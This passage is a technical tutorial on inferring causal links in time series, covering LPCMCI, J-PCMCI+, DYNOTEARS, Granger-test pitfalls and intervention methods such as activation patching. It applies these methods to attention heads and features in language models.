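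Both methods assume that the recording includes every common driver. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) introduced LPCMCI, a method that drops this assumption. Suppose a hidden unit drives $U$ and $V$ at the same step, and each also depends on its own past. Given $V$'s past, $U$'s past doesn't help predict $V_t$, which rules out an influence from $U_t$ to $V_t$. The same reasoning rules out the reverse, but $U_t$ and $V_t$ are still correlated. LPCMCI therefore draws a double-headed arrow between them, which means that neither unit influences the other and a hidden driver links them.

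Often the data fit both an influence of one unit on another and a hidden driver of both, and LPCMCI marks the undetermined end of the link with a circle. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) notes that even an unlimited recording often cannot narrow the answer to a single graph.

Gerhardus and Runge tried LPCMCI on three years of daily flow in three Bavarian rivers, where the correct links are known from geography. Most versions of the search correctly found that the Iller influences the Danube at Dillingen. All of them linked the Iller and the Isar by a double-headed arrow, which is plausible because both rivers respond to the same weather. The versions with the most search rounds also wrongly drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube at Dillingen, which is upstream of where the Isar joins the Danube. Heavy rain probably violated the assumption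 that the relationships stay constant.

### Combining recordings from different settings

A researcher with recordings from many prompts, or from runs with different interventions, can use the differences between them. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) introduces J-PCMCI+, which pools the datasets and adds context variables that describe the conditions of each one, such as the intervention applied. By assumption, contexts can influence units but not the reverse, so the direction of these links is known. Links from contexts can also help to orient links between units, as memory does in PCMCI+.

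J-PCMCI+ can also correct for some unrecorded contexts by adding one label for the dataset and another for the time step. Conditioning on the dataset label removes anything constant within a dataset but different between datasets, such as the shift shared by two units in the earlier example of pooled prompts. Conditioning on the time label removes any driver that follows the same course in every dataset, such as a drift with token position. Conditioning on these labels cannot remove drivers that vary both between and within prompts, which include most of what a text is about.

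The dataset label determines every context that is constant within a dataset, so a test that conditioned on both would make such a context look irrelevant. J-PCMCI+ therefore searches for links from recorded contexts before it introduces the labels. In simulations with five units and three contexts, leaving out the hidden contexts produced extra false links between units, and including the labels prevented this. The guarantee requires both the number of datasets and their length to grow, and it does not cover hidden units. Researchers have since applied J-PCMCI+ to a language model's learned features, as a later section describes.

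### Fitting the whole graph at once

Sparse vector autoregression replaces the sequence of tests with a single penalized regression for each unit. The most common version, the Lasso, minimizes the squared prediction errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. As with the penalty in neural Granger causality, the coefficients that remain nonzero are the arrows. The Lasso can handle more predictors than time steps, but if several predictors carry nearly the same information, it may keep one and drop the rest. In simulations by Runge and colleagues, its average detection rate was similar to PCMCI's. But even with ten units, it consistently missed a significant share of the links, whereas PCMCI found 99 per cent of them in more than 70 per cent of runs.

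Simultaneous links are harder to fit this way, because the result must not contain loops such as $U_t \to V_t \to U_t$. Checking every loop-free graph is impossible for more than a few units. A method called NOTEARS avoids this by expressing the absence of loops as a smooth equation. If $S$ is the matrix of simultaneous weights among $d$ units, and $S \circ S$ contains their squares, then the graph has no loops exactly when

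$$\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{S \circ S}\big) - d = 0.$$

For two units with weights $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions, the left-hand side is $2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. An ordinary optimizer can therefore adjust all the weights together while pushing this quantity towards zero.

Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, applied the idea to time series. *Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (2024) gives the resulting problem as

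$$\min_{S,\,W}\; \frac{1}{2T}\,\lVert X - XS - X_{\text{lag}}W \rVert^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert S \rVert_1 + \lVert W \rVert_1\big) \quad \text{with } S \text{ free of loops},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $W$ contains the lagged weights. Lagged links need no such constraint because they cannot form a loop in time. Without $S$, the problem is simply the Lasso.

With the squared-error criterion, the inferred direction of a simultaneous link can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose $V = U + \text{noise}$, where $U$ and the noise each have variance 1. Ignoring the penalty, the graph $U \to V$ leaves a total error variance of $1 + 1 = 2$, while $V \to U$ leaves $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, so minimizing the error gives the correct direction. If the researcher divides $V$ by 10, the totals become 1.01 and 0.52, and the inferred direction is wrong. If both variables are rescaled to variance 1,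 the totals are equal. This matters for attention heads because their norms are not comparable between layers. Günther and colleagues rescaled their simulated data so that methods could not infer directions from the variances alone.

### When the recordings determine the graph

All these methods depend on different graphs producing different recordings. A theorem by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf shows that this holds for lagged links under four assumptions.

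| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Causal sufficiency | The recording includes every common driver of the recorded units. |
| Causal Markov condition | Given a unit's parents, nothing else in the past helps to predict it. |
| Faithfulness | Every real influence leaves a statistical dependence, whatever else the test conditions on. |
| No simultaneous effects | Every influence takes at least one time step. |

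To see why these are enough, take a candidate link from $X_{t-k}$ to $Y_t$, and let $R$ be the rest of the recorded past.

If there is no arrow from $X_{t-k}$ to $Y_t$, $R$ contains all of $Y_t$'s parents, because none of them is simultaneous with $Y_t$ and the recording is complete. By the Markov condition, $X_{t-k}$ then adds no information about $Y_t$ beyond what $R$ gives. If there is an arrow, faithfulness guarantees that $X_{t-k}$ does add information. So the arrow exists exactly when $X_{t-k}$ and $Y_t$ remain dependent given $R$, and it can only point forwards in time. Repeating this test for every pair and lag gives the whole graph.

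The chapter *Time Series* in Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf's 2017 textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* has a shorter proof. Two graphs that imply the same independences must link the same pairs of variables, and time order fixes the direction of every link, so the graphs are identical. Wünsche (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Time Series*, states the corresponding result for Granger causality. Under these assumptions, one unit directly influences another if and only if the first Granger-causes the second in a test that includes all the remaining units. Runge and colleagues proved that PCMCI recovers the same graph with unlimited data if the relationships are also stationary.

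The Markov condition is the least worrying of the four, since it holds if each unit is a function of its parents and independent noise. Faithfulness is more restrictive. For example, PCMCI would usually drop both inputs of the earlier exclusive-or in its first round and never find them, because neither input helps predict the output without the other.

In *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) simulated a violation of causal sufficiency, in which a hidden driver reached $X$ after one step and $Y$ after two. Granger causality wrongly found an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. Their own method, which accepts a graph only if its residuals are independent of the other series, gave no answer. They also proved that simultaneous links are recoverable if every unit influences its own later values, the data are faithful and the units form no feedback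 loops. A transformer reading a fixed text does not satisfy the first condition, and the next section considers how neural networks violate the others.

The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. Runge and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method based on independence tests can guarantee a given accuracy at a given sample size, because a real dependence can be arbitrarily weak.

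### Accuracy on simulated systems

Large real datasets with known causal links are rare, so developers mostly test their methods on simulations. In the 2026 rerun of Runge's standard test, PCMCI+ analysed 500 steps from each of five units with long memories, using a 1 per cent threshold. It found 66 per cent of the true lagged links and 87 per cent of the true simultaneous ones, and falsely reported 0.4 per cent of the absent lagged links and 0.6 per cent of the absent simultaneous ones. It also identified the correct direction of 75 per cent of the simultaneous links.

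Much of PCMCI+'s advantage depends on that memory. When the series have little of it, PCMCI+ performs about as well as the ordinary PC algorithm, according to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023). This matters for sparse features, which are often active at isolated tokens. LPCMCI did no better than older methods on discrete variables, and its results got worse with more search rounds.

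Network size and nonlinearity both reduce accuracy. In linear simulations with 150 time steps and five lags, conditioning on the whole past found about 80 per cent of the links among five units but 40 per cent among 20. PCMCI still worked with 100 units. With a flexible nonlinear test, conditioning on the whole past produced too many false positives in networks of ten or more units, and PCMCI produced slightly too many in larger networks.

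Results are weaker when some variables are hidden. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, independently evaluated LPCMCI and found it much better than random guessing but far from optimal. It did best on each variable's dependence on its own past and worst on lagged links between variables, the links a Granger-type analysis is meant to find.

Pamfil and colleagues found that DYNOTEARS, an optimization method, outperformed its competitors on simulated data, especially with many variables. It remains competitive. *ITSY* (2026), which introduces a method for irregularly sampled series, uses DYNOTEARS as a baseline and reports superior performance from it when no observations are missing. The baseline discards every weight below 0.3, which is another reason to put all traces on a common scale first.

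### A thousand attention heads

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Testing every ordered pair at five lags takes

$$1{,}024 \times 1{,}023 \times 5 = 5{,}237{,}760$$

tests. If no head influenced any other, a 1 per cent threshold would still give about 52,000 arrows. Suppose instead that each head has five real incoming arrows and the test detects 80 per cent of them. The result would contain about 4,100 real arrows and 52,300 false ones, so 93 per cent of the arrows would be wrong. Even the 0.4 per cent false-positive rate of PCMCI+ in the five-unit simulation would mean about 20,000 false arrows at this scale.

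Conditioning on everything is not possible either, because a full regression has $1{,}024 \times 5 = 5{,}120$ predictors for each head and a single text may have only 100 tokens. PCMCI avoids fitting all the predictors together, but Runge and colleagues designed it for tens to hundreds of variables. In the worst case, its search would take about 27 billion tests here.

One response is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported arrows that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position $r$ by $m/r$. To keep the rate at 10 per cent, the researcher finds the last position where the result is at most 0.1 and accepts every arrow up to that point. Accepting 4,096 arrows would require p-values of about 0.00008 or less. Reaching that threshold takes a correlation of nearly 0.4 with 100 tokens, but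 only 0.04 with 10,000. The method corrects only for chance, so false arrows from unrecorded common drivers remain.

Stability selection asks whether an arrow recurs in different parts of the data. The researcher repeats the search on random halves of the prompts and keeps only arrows that appear in, say, 90 per cent of the runs. If each run selects $q$ of $p$ predictors for a head, and $\pi$ is the required share of runs, a standard bound on the expected number of false arrows into that head is

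$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With $q = 20$, $p = 5{,}120$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is about 0.1 per head, or 100 for the whole model. It assumes that all irrelevant predictors are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when heads are correlated. If two heads have nearly identical traces, each may be chosen in about half of the runs, and stability selection would then discard both. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* applies a related resampling method to PCMCI+.

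Grouping the heads in each layer into one unit reduces the number of tests to 4,960, which still leaves about 50 false arrows at a 1 per cent threshold. PCMCI can use vectors as units if the researcher chooses a suitable test, but an arrow between two layers does not identify the heads responsible.

Pooling prompts increases the amount of data instead. With five lags, a hundred prompts of 100 tokens give 9,500 usable rows, still fewer than two for each coefficient in the full regression. A thousand prompts give about 19. But pooling assumes that the heads influence one another in the same way in every prompt, which may be false because attention depends on content. The labels in J-PCMCI+ can correct for a head that is more active throughout one prompt than another, but not for an influence that is positive in some prompts and negative in others.

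The architecture also reduces the search. In a fixed-text run, a lagged influence can only run from a lower layer to a higher one, which leaves 2,539,520 possible arrows. The other 2,698,240 are impossible, and testing them shows how reliable the method is. At a 1 per cent threshold, chance alone should produce about 27,000 impossible arrows. If the test finds many more, something other than direct influence is creating dependence between the heads, and it has probably produced false arrows among the permitted ones too.

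## When activity that comes first is not a cause

A Granger test can indicate directed influence between two units that have no effect on each other, or miss a strong influence, even with plenty of data, enough lags and a proper correction for multiple tests. These errors have several sources, and each leaves different signs in the results.

### A driver that reaches one unit first

Suppose $Z$ takes an independent random value at every step, and two units pick it up after different delays:

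$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + \eta_t.$$

$Z$ and both noise terms have variance 1. $Y$'s own past does not help predict $Y_t$, because each earlier value depends on a different draw of $Z$, so the restricted variance is 2. But $X_{t-1}$ contains $Z_{t-2}$, the same draw that enters $Y_t$, plus noise of equal variance. Adding $X$'s past therefore lowers the variance to 1.5 and gives a log ratio of $\ln(2/1.5) = 0.288$. This is larger than the 0.148 produced by the real influence in the first worked example, even though setting $X$ to a different value would not change $Y$.

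The test finds no influence from $Y$ to $X$, because $Z$ affects $X$ before it affects $Y$. The result is a one-way arrow from $X$ to $Y$. More data makes this arrow look more convincing, as the expected $F$ rises from about 167 with 500 steps to about 1,667 with 5,000.

Attention can produce this arrangement. Let $Z$ be a neuron in layer 2, and let $X$ and $Y$ be heads in layer 3 that attend one and two tokens back, respectively. Both heads carry the neuron's signal forward through the residual stream, but $Y$ does so one token later than $X$. Heads in the same layer cannot influence each other in a run on fixed text, so an arrow between them is false. The text itself also drives every unit in the model.

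A hidden driver's effect on the test results depends on its timing and memory. The table gives the log ratios from one-lag tests. A memory of 0.8 means $Z$ keeps 0.8 of its previous value and still has variance 1.

| Memory of $Z$ | When $Z$ reaches $Y$ | $X \to Y$ | $Y \to X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same step as $X$ | 0 | 0 |
| None | One step after $X$ | 0.288 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Same step as $X$ | 0.066 | 0.066 |
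| 0.8 | One step after $X$ | 0.179 | 0.037 |

Arrows in both directions are therefore a warning sign, and *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) recommends excluding such pairs. The paper proves that, under assumptions including faithfulness, a hidden driver can produce a one-way arrow only if it reaches the supposed effect later than it reaches the supposed cause. This happens in real data, and the paper gives the prices of butter and cheese as an example. It may be common in transformers, because attention delivers the same information to different units after different numbers of tokens.

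A hidden unit that lies between two others causes a milder error. In *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, Elvira (2026) simulated a chain of five units and hid the third. A Granger test on the other four found both real direct links but also three false ones, including a link from unit 2 to unit 4. Unit 2 does influence unit 4, but only through the hidden unit. The $F$ statistic for this link rose from 19 with 2,000 steps to 800 with 50,000. A method that explicitly modelled the hidden unit recovered the whole chain, provided the researcher specified that there were five units.

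The most direct way to check for a common driver is to record it and include it in the test. With $Z$'s past in both regressions, $Y$'s residual variance is 1 with or without $X$, so the false arrow disappears. In a language model, the obvious candidates are the tokens, the position in the text and the activations of lower layers. If the driver is unknown, LPCMCI can sometimes mark a link as possibly due to one. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (Arai, 2019) proposes a modified Granger test. In simulations where the ordinary test found false links, the modified test removed the effect of hidden common inputs. *Amortized Causal Discovery* (2020) trains one model on many systems with different connections and reports that the model learns to reduce the effect of hidden drivers, but this doesn't guarantee that the remaining links are causal.

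### When nothing is random

Recording every driver creates the opposite problem. A forward pass normally adds no noise, so apart from rounding, the tokens so far determine every activation up to that point. If an ideal predictor of $Y_t$ already uses all the earlier tokens, adding $X$'s past cannot improve it, because $X$'s past is a function of those tokens. Controlling fully for the text would therefore remove every arrow, true or false. If the analysis controls for only part of the text, such as the last few tokens, both true and false arrows may remain.

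*Quantifying causal influences* makes the same point about any three variables. If $X$ copies $Z$, then $X$ adds no information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known, however strongly $X$ influences $Y$. James and colleagues trace the confusion to treating conditioning as subtraction, as if conditioning on $Z$ removed its influence and left the rest of what $X$ and $Y$ share.

A unit's own past can hide an influence in the same way, as it did for Ay and Polani's pair of units. Suppose again that two units copy each other:

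$$X_t = Y_{t-1}, \qquad Y_t = X_{t-1}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ each copy the other's previous value, starting from two independent fair bits. If the test includes one step of $Y$'s history, the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit, because $Y_{t-1}$ comes from one starting bit and $Y_t$ from the other. If it includes two steps, the transfer entropy is zero, because $Y_t = X_{t-1} = Y_{t-2}$. Each unit is still the other's only cause, but neither improves the prediction of the other once two steps of the target's history are included. Adding lags of the target, which was a sensible check for false arrows earlier, therefore removes a true arrow here.

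This violates faithfulness, because $X_{t-1}$ influences $Y_t$ but the two are independent given $Y_{t-2}$, so the theorem that recordings determine the graph doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't apply when one part of a network compensates for changes in another.

The transfer entropy becomes positive with a little noise, but *Quantifying causal influences* warns that it still doesn't measure the strength of the influence correctly. The table shows the results when each copy has a fixed probability of being wrong. The last column gives the change in the probability that $Y$ is 1 at the next step when a researcher sets $X$ to 1 instead of 0.

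| Copying errors | Transfer entropy (bits) | Effect of setting $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The transfer entropy is more than three times as high with 10 per cent errors as with 1 per cent, although the influence is weaker.

Language models are rarely as predictable as the copying units, because each new token brings information that no unit's past contains. This new information acts like noise, so Granger tests can work. The tests are more likely to fail this way in a recurrent network that runs without input, or in a model that has started to repeat itself.

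### Recovering the cause from its effect

Researchers who study deterministic systems, such as ecological models, have developed a test that reverses Granger's idea. If $X$ influences $Y$, $Y$'s history should contain traces of $X$, so it should be possible to estimate $X$ from that history.

Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, give an example in which $X$ influences $Y$ but not the reverse:

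$$X_t = 3.9X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2X_{t-1}).$$

Starting from $X = 0.4$ and $Y = 0.2$, the next value of $Y$ is 0.5328. Someone who knows the equations and sees only $Y$'s two values can solve for $X$:

$$\frac{1}{0.2}\left(1 - 0.2 - \frac{0.5328}{3.7 \times 0.2}\right) = 0.4.$$

From there, the equation for $X$ gives its next value, 0.936. Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger test would find a false arrow from $Y$ to $X$, since $Y$'s past predicts $X$. This is true if the test predicts $X$ badly from $X$'s own past, as a linear test would. A perfect nonlinear test would find no arrow from $Y$ to $X$, because $X$'s own past already determines its next value. It would also find no arrow from $X$ to $Y$, because two past values of $Y$ determine $X$ and therefore $Y$'s next value. Sugihara (2024), in *Robust methods to detect coupling among nonlinear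 dynamic time series*, calls Granger-based methods ill-posed for such systems.

The alternative is convergent cross mapping, which *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) describes and extends. To test whether $X$ influences $Y$, the researcher represents $Y$'s state at each step by its last few values. For a given step, the method finds the other steps where $Y$'s recent values were most similar, and uses the values of $X$ at those steps to estimate $X$ at the given step. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values. If $X$ influences $Y$, the score should converge, meaning that it rises and levels off as the method has more steps to search.

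When $X$ influences $Y$ very strongly, $Y$ may follow $X$ so closely that each can be estimated from the other, and cross mapping then makes a one-way influence look mutual. Ye and colleagues address this by estimating each series from the other at a range of earlier and later steps. If $X$ influences $Y$ after a delay, estimates of $X$ from $Y$ should be most accurate for earlier steps, and estimates of $Y$ from $X$ for later steps. In simulations, this reliably distinguished strong one-way influence from mutual influence. In a chain of four units, the estimates were most accurate about two steps back for direct influences, four for influences through one other unit, and six for the influence of the first unit on the last.

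The method gives the right answer for the copying units, but for a poor reason, since it would report mutual influence between any two units that repeat with the same period, whether or not they are connected. *Inferring causality from noisy time series data* (2016) found the method fairly reliable at low noise levels, but at higher levels its scores fell in proportion to the noise added. *Convergent Cross-Mapping and Pairwise Asymmetric Inference* (2014) gives examples in which the method's results contradict ordinary ideas of which variable drives which.

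Among neural networks, cross mapping best suits recurrent networks that generate their own activity. It is a poor choice for a transformer processing text, because when two units respond to the same words, each one's activity can be estimated from the other's whether or not either influences the other.

### Influence within a single step

A test that uses only past values misses any influence between layers at the same token and may detect a lagged influence instead.

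Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, give an example that fits a transformer well. Let $X$ be a lower-layer unit and $Y$ a higher-layer one, with

$$Y_t = 0.6X_t + 0.8S_t,$$

where $S$ is something else in the text that nobody recorded. Nearby words tend to be related, so $X$ keeps 0.7 of its previous value and $S$ keeps 0.9, each with fresh noise of variance 1. All of $X$'s influence on $Y$ takes place within a single token. But a regression on past values gives

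$$Y_t = 0.9Y_{t-1} - 0.12X_{t-1} + \text{residual}.$$

With 500 tokens, the expected $F$ is about 12, well above the threshold. The test detects an influence, but with the wrong lag and the wrong sign. This happens because $Y_{t-1}$ is a mixture of $X_{t-1}$ and $S_{t-1}$. $X$ fades faster than $S$, so the regression uses $X_{t-1}$ to correct for the part of $Y_{t-1}$ that will fade sooner.

The residuals of $X$ and $Y$ at the same token have a correlation of 0.6, which is a sign of a problem. Statistics based on correlations cannot identify what produces this correlation. Winkler and colleagues show that the same recordings fit a model in which $Y$ influences $X$ within a step and each influences the other across steps. A transformer rules that model out because it computes the lower layer first.

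Adding $X_t$ to the regression makes the false lagged coefficient larger in magnitude, at −0.54. The error comes from including $Y_{t-1}$, which predicts $Y_t$ without influencing it. If the researcher leaves out $Y$'s own past, as Lizier and Prokopenko's rule would suggest for a fixed text, the regression correctly gives 0.6 for $X_t$ and zero for $X_{t-1}$.

### Recording too coarsely

Skipping steps can replace a true arrow with a false one. Take the chain from the previous section, in which $X$ keeps 0.8 of its previous value, $Z_t = 0.6X_{t-1}$ plus noise and $Y_t = 0.6Z_{t-1}$ plus noise. If the researcher records only every second step, substituting one equation into another gives

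$$Z_t = 0.48X_{t-2} + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_t = 0.36X_{t-2} + \text{noise}.$$

In the recording, the step before $t$ is $t-2$. The true arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ has disappeared, and a new arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$. Conditioning on $Z$ cannot remove the new arrow, because the value of $Z$ that carried the influence was not recorded. More generally, according to Elvira, if one lag is enough to describe the full recording, keeping only every $m$th step raises the coefficient matrix to the power $m$, so paths of $m$ links look like single links.

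Saving activations only at every second token or every fourth layer creates this problem, and averaging over sentences can make a one-way influence look mutual. In Winkler and colleagues' simulations, both skipping samples and averaging caused the standard Granger test to indicate influence in the wrong direction. Tests of the net direction, which subtract the log ratio for one direction from the log ratio for the other, did not produce this error.

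Every step of an artificial network is available, so a researcher can check whether the recording's resolution affects the result by running the test on the full recording and again after dropping every other step. If the arrows change a great deal, conclusions from any recording coarser than the network's own steps are doubtful.

### Noise on the driver

Measurement noise can reverse the apparent direction of an influence if it affects the driver more than the unit it drives. Suppose $X$ keeps 0.9 of its previous value and has variance 1, and $Y$ copies $X$'s previous value exactly. The recording of $Y$ is accurate, but the recording of $X$ includes added noise with variance 4. $Y$'s past is then a delayed but noise-free record of $X$, so it helps to predict $X$ even when all of $X$'s noisy past is in the regression. With enough lags, the log ratio is 0.066 from $Y$ to $X$ and 0.046 from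 $X$ to $Y$.

Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, analysed a similar pair of units. They showed that only noise on the driver can create a false arrow back to it, and that this arrow gets stronger as the driver's memory and noise increase. Noise on either unit can hide the true arrow. In two of their simulations, the direction appeared completely reversed. They recovered the true direction by fitting a model that treats the recordings as noisy versions of hidden series.

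If the noise affects all units equally, it mainly causes true links to be missed. Elvira added noise to every unit of a five-unit chain and ran a Granger test on 500 steps. The test found all the true links when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, but only 38 per cent of them when it was 2. A method that modelled the noise found all the true links but also reported many small false ones.

A recorded trace may be a poor measure of a concept even though researchers can read a network's activations almost exactly. Suppose a concept is active in layer 5 and passes to layer 10, but the sparse feature that represents it in layer 5 often fails to fire. If the layer 10 feature is more reliable, its past may predict the layer 5 feature better than that feature's own past does. A Granger test would then indicate an influence from layer 10 to layer 5, which is impossible in a fixed-text run. Replacing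 the sparse feature with a projection of the full activation onto the same direction would show whether the unreliable firing caused the false result.

### Influence that switches on and off

An attention head may pass on a signal at some tokens and ignore it at others. Let $A_t$ be 1 when the head attends to the previous token and 0 otherwise, and let

$$Y_t = A_t X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $X$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent random draws with variance 1. If the head attends at a random 10 per cent of tokens, a regression on the whole text estimates an average coefficient of 0.1 and a log ratio of 0.009. With 500 tokens, the test would miss the influence about four times in ten. At the 50 or so tokens where the head attends, the coefficient is 1 and the log ratio is 0.693.

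Butler and colleagues call a system causally stationary if each variable depends on its parents in the same way at every step. A transformer meets this condition when the analysis includes the attention weight, because the rule for $Y_t$ never changes. Without the weight, the influence of $X$ seems to come and go. Researchers can record attention weights, so they can fix this by using the product $A_t X_{t-1}$ as a predictor. Selecting only the tokens with high attention also works here, but if two units both affect where the head attends, selecting on its attention can make them appear related when they are not.

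The choice of texts can also determine whether an influence is visible. In the earlier exclusive-or system, $X$'s past gives no information about $Y$ when $Z$ is 1 half of the time, but it gives 0.53 bits when $Z$ is 1 a tenth of the time. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) makes the general point that information measures depend on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the connection. An arrow that appears on news articles and disappears on computer code may therefore reflect a difference between the texts rather than a difference in what the network does.

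### Shuffled and reversed recordings

Shuffled data can provide a significance threshold for cross mapping as well as for Granger tests. *Reconstructing dynamics of foodborne disease outbreaks in the US cattle market* compared each cross-mapping score with scores from 399 randomized series. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a real score must rank among the top 20 of the 400.

A shuffle test can rule out only explanations whose effects survive the shuffling. Shuffling the steps within a trace destroys its autocorrelation, so two unrelated units that vary slowly may still score higher than their shuffled versions. Pairing traces from different prompts avoids this problem, but both methods remove the dependence that a common driver creates between units. In the example at the start of this section, the log ratio would fall from 0.288 to about zero after shuffling, so the false arrow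 would pass the test.

Neuroscientists can partly control for a shared driver by showing an animal the same picture twice and pairing one unit's activity on the first showing with the other's on the second. Any dependence that remains must come from the picture. This does not work for a network, which produces identical activations when it reads the same text twice. The closest substitute is to pair prompts that share a template and differ in a few words, which keeps the part of the driver that comes from the template.

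Another control is to reverse the recordings in time. If one trace predicts another only because both mix the same independent signals, reversing them does not change how well it predicts, because their correlations are the same in either direction. A real influence should look weaker or switch direction. Winkler and colleagues therefore take the net log ratio, $X \to Y$ minus $Y \to X$, and subtract the same quantity computed on the reversed data. A positive difference indicates that $X$ drives $Y$. They proved that this gives the correct direction when the influence between two units runs only one way, the system is linear and the residuals are uncorrelated.

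| System | Net, forwards | Net, reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ influences $Y$ with weight 0.4 (first worked example) | 0.148 | −0.109 | 0.257 |
| $X$ influences $Y$, with recording noise on $X$ | −0.020 | −0.147 | 0.127 |
| Common driver reaches $X$ first | 0.288 | −0.288 | 0.575 |

Reversal corrects the mistake caused by noise on the driver. The net log ratio pointed from $Y$ to $X$, but the difference is positive. The common driver still receives the highest score of all, because a driver that reaches $X$ first when the recording runs forwards reaches $Y$ first when it runs backwards. In simulations by Winkler and colleagues, their method produced almost no false arrows from noise, but it could not rule out a hidden common cause. *Robustly estimating the flow direction of information in complex physical systems* (Nolte, 2007) introduced the phase slope index, which is also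 insensitive to mixtures of independent signals.

Influences between layers at the same token usually make the residuals correlated, so a transformer often does not meet the conditions of the proof. Time reversal is better suited to recurrent networks.

### Counting impossible arrows

A neural network's architecture rules out some directions of influence, which provides a control that brain researchers lack. Any arrow that a test reports in one of these directions is an example of prediction without influence. The fraction of forbidden arrows that the test reports therefore measures how often this happens with the network, texts and settings in use.

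In other fields, researchers exclude impossible links from the search. Elvira compared methods on simulated recordings from nine channels inside a heart, where electrical waves spread only between neighbouring sites. In every setting, the most accurate method excluded links between distant sites. For a wave travelling in a circle, with moderate noise, a Granger test on all the channels scored 0.13 out of 1, and the best method restricted to neighbours scored 0.88. Excluding impossible links makes the graph more accurate but also discards the evidence about how often the test is wrong.

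That evidence gives a rough estimate of how many permitted arrows are false. Suppose a test with a 1 per cent threshold reports 12 per cent of the impossible arrows and 15 per cent of the permitted ones. Chance accounts for only one of the 12 percentage points. If permitted pairs with no influence between them produce arrows at the same 12 per cent rate, up to $12/15 = 80$ per cent of the reported permitted arrows could be false.

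The assumption that the two rates are the same may not hold. A language model's last layer contains its prediction of the next token. When the prediction is good, the last layer's activations also predict how the first layer will respond to that token, even though nothing passes from the last layer to the first in a fixed-text run. Impossible arrows from high layers to low ones may therefore be unusually common. An opposite bias can arise when a word affects a low-layer unit immediately and a high-layer unit only some tokens later, through attention. This common-driver pattern, described at the start of the section, produces false arrows from low layers to high ones, the direction the architecture permits.

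It therefore makes sense to calculate the rate separately for arrows within a layer and arrows that run downwards, and to compare pairs at similar lags. A high rate is strong evidence that the test responds to shared input. A low rate makes the results as a whole more credible, but it doesn't show that any particular arrow is correct.

### What order in time can rule out

An activation cannot influence anything the network computed before it. This is certain and requires no statistical assumptions. However, "before" refers to the order of computation, which may differ from the order on the time axis. When a transformer processes a whole text at once, it finishes layer 3 for every token before it starts layer 10. Layer 10 at token 5 therefore cannot influence layer 3 at token 6, even though token 5 comes first in the text.

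When units are active repeatedly, seeing $X$ before $Y$ also doesn't rule out influence from $Y$ to $X$. The later value of $Y$ did not influence the earlier value of $X$, but a still earlier value of $Y$ may have, as in the two units that copy each other.

A Granger test provides evidence about dependence as well as order. If the data are faithful, the traces are accurate and the recording includes every step, a one-way arrow from $X$ to $Y$ has two possible explanations. Either $X$ influences $Y$, perhaps through other units, or something unrecorded affects $X$ before it affects $Y$. Both can produce exactly the same recordings, but they differ in what would happen to $Y$ if a researcher set $X$ to a new value.

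## Checking an inferred arrow by intervention

A researcher who has inferred an arrow from A to B can test it by running the network again with A set to a different value and checking whether B changes. Common methods differ in where the new value comes from and how far the change can spread.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a way to reduce the risk of activations that never occur in normal use. Resample ablation, which McGrath and colleagues used, replaces the output with the unit's output on a different, randomly chosen prompt.

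Activation patching also copies a value from another run, but the researcher picks a prompt that differs from the original in a chosen way, such as one name. If B changes, A carries information about that name, and that information affects B.

Both methods measure total influence, because the change in A spreads through everything downstream. Path patching measures A's direct influence on B by changing only what B receives from A. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two cases where this difference matters. In the first, A affects an output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching gives similar results in both cases, but path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second.

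Suppose A acts on B both directly and through a unit C, with

$$C = \max(0, A - 2), \qquad B = A + C.$$

On the current prompt A is 3, and on another prompt it is 1.

| Test | A | C | B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Zero ablation of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Activation patching, A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Path patching, only B receives A = 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

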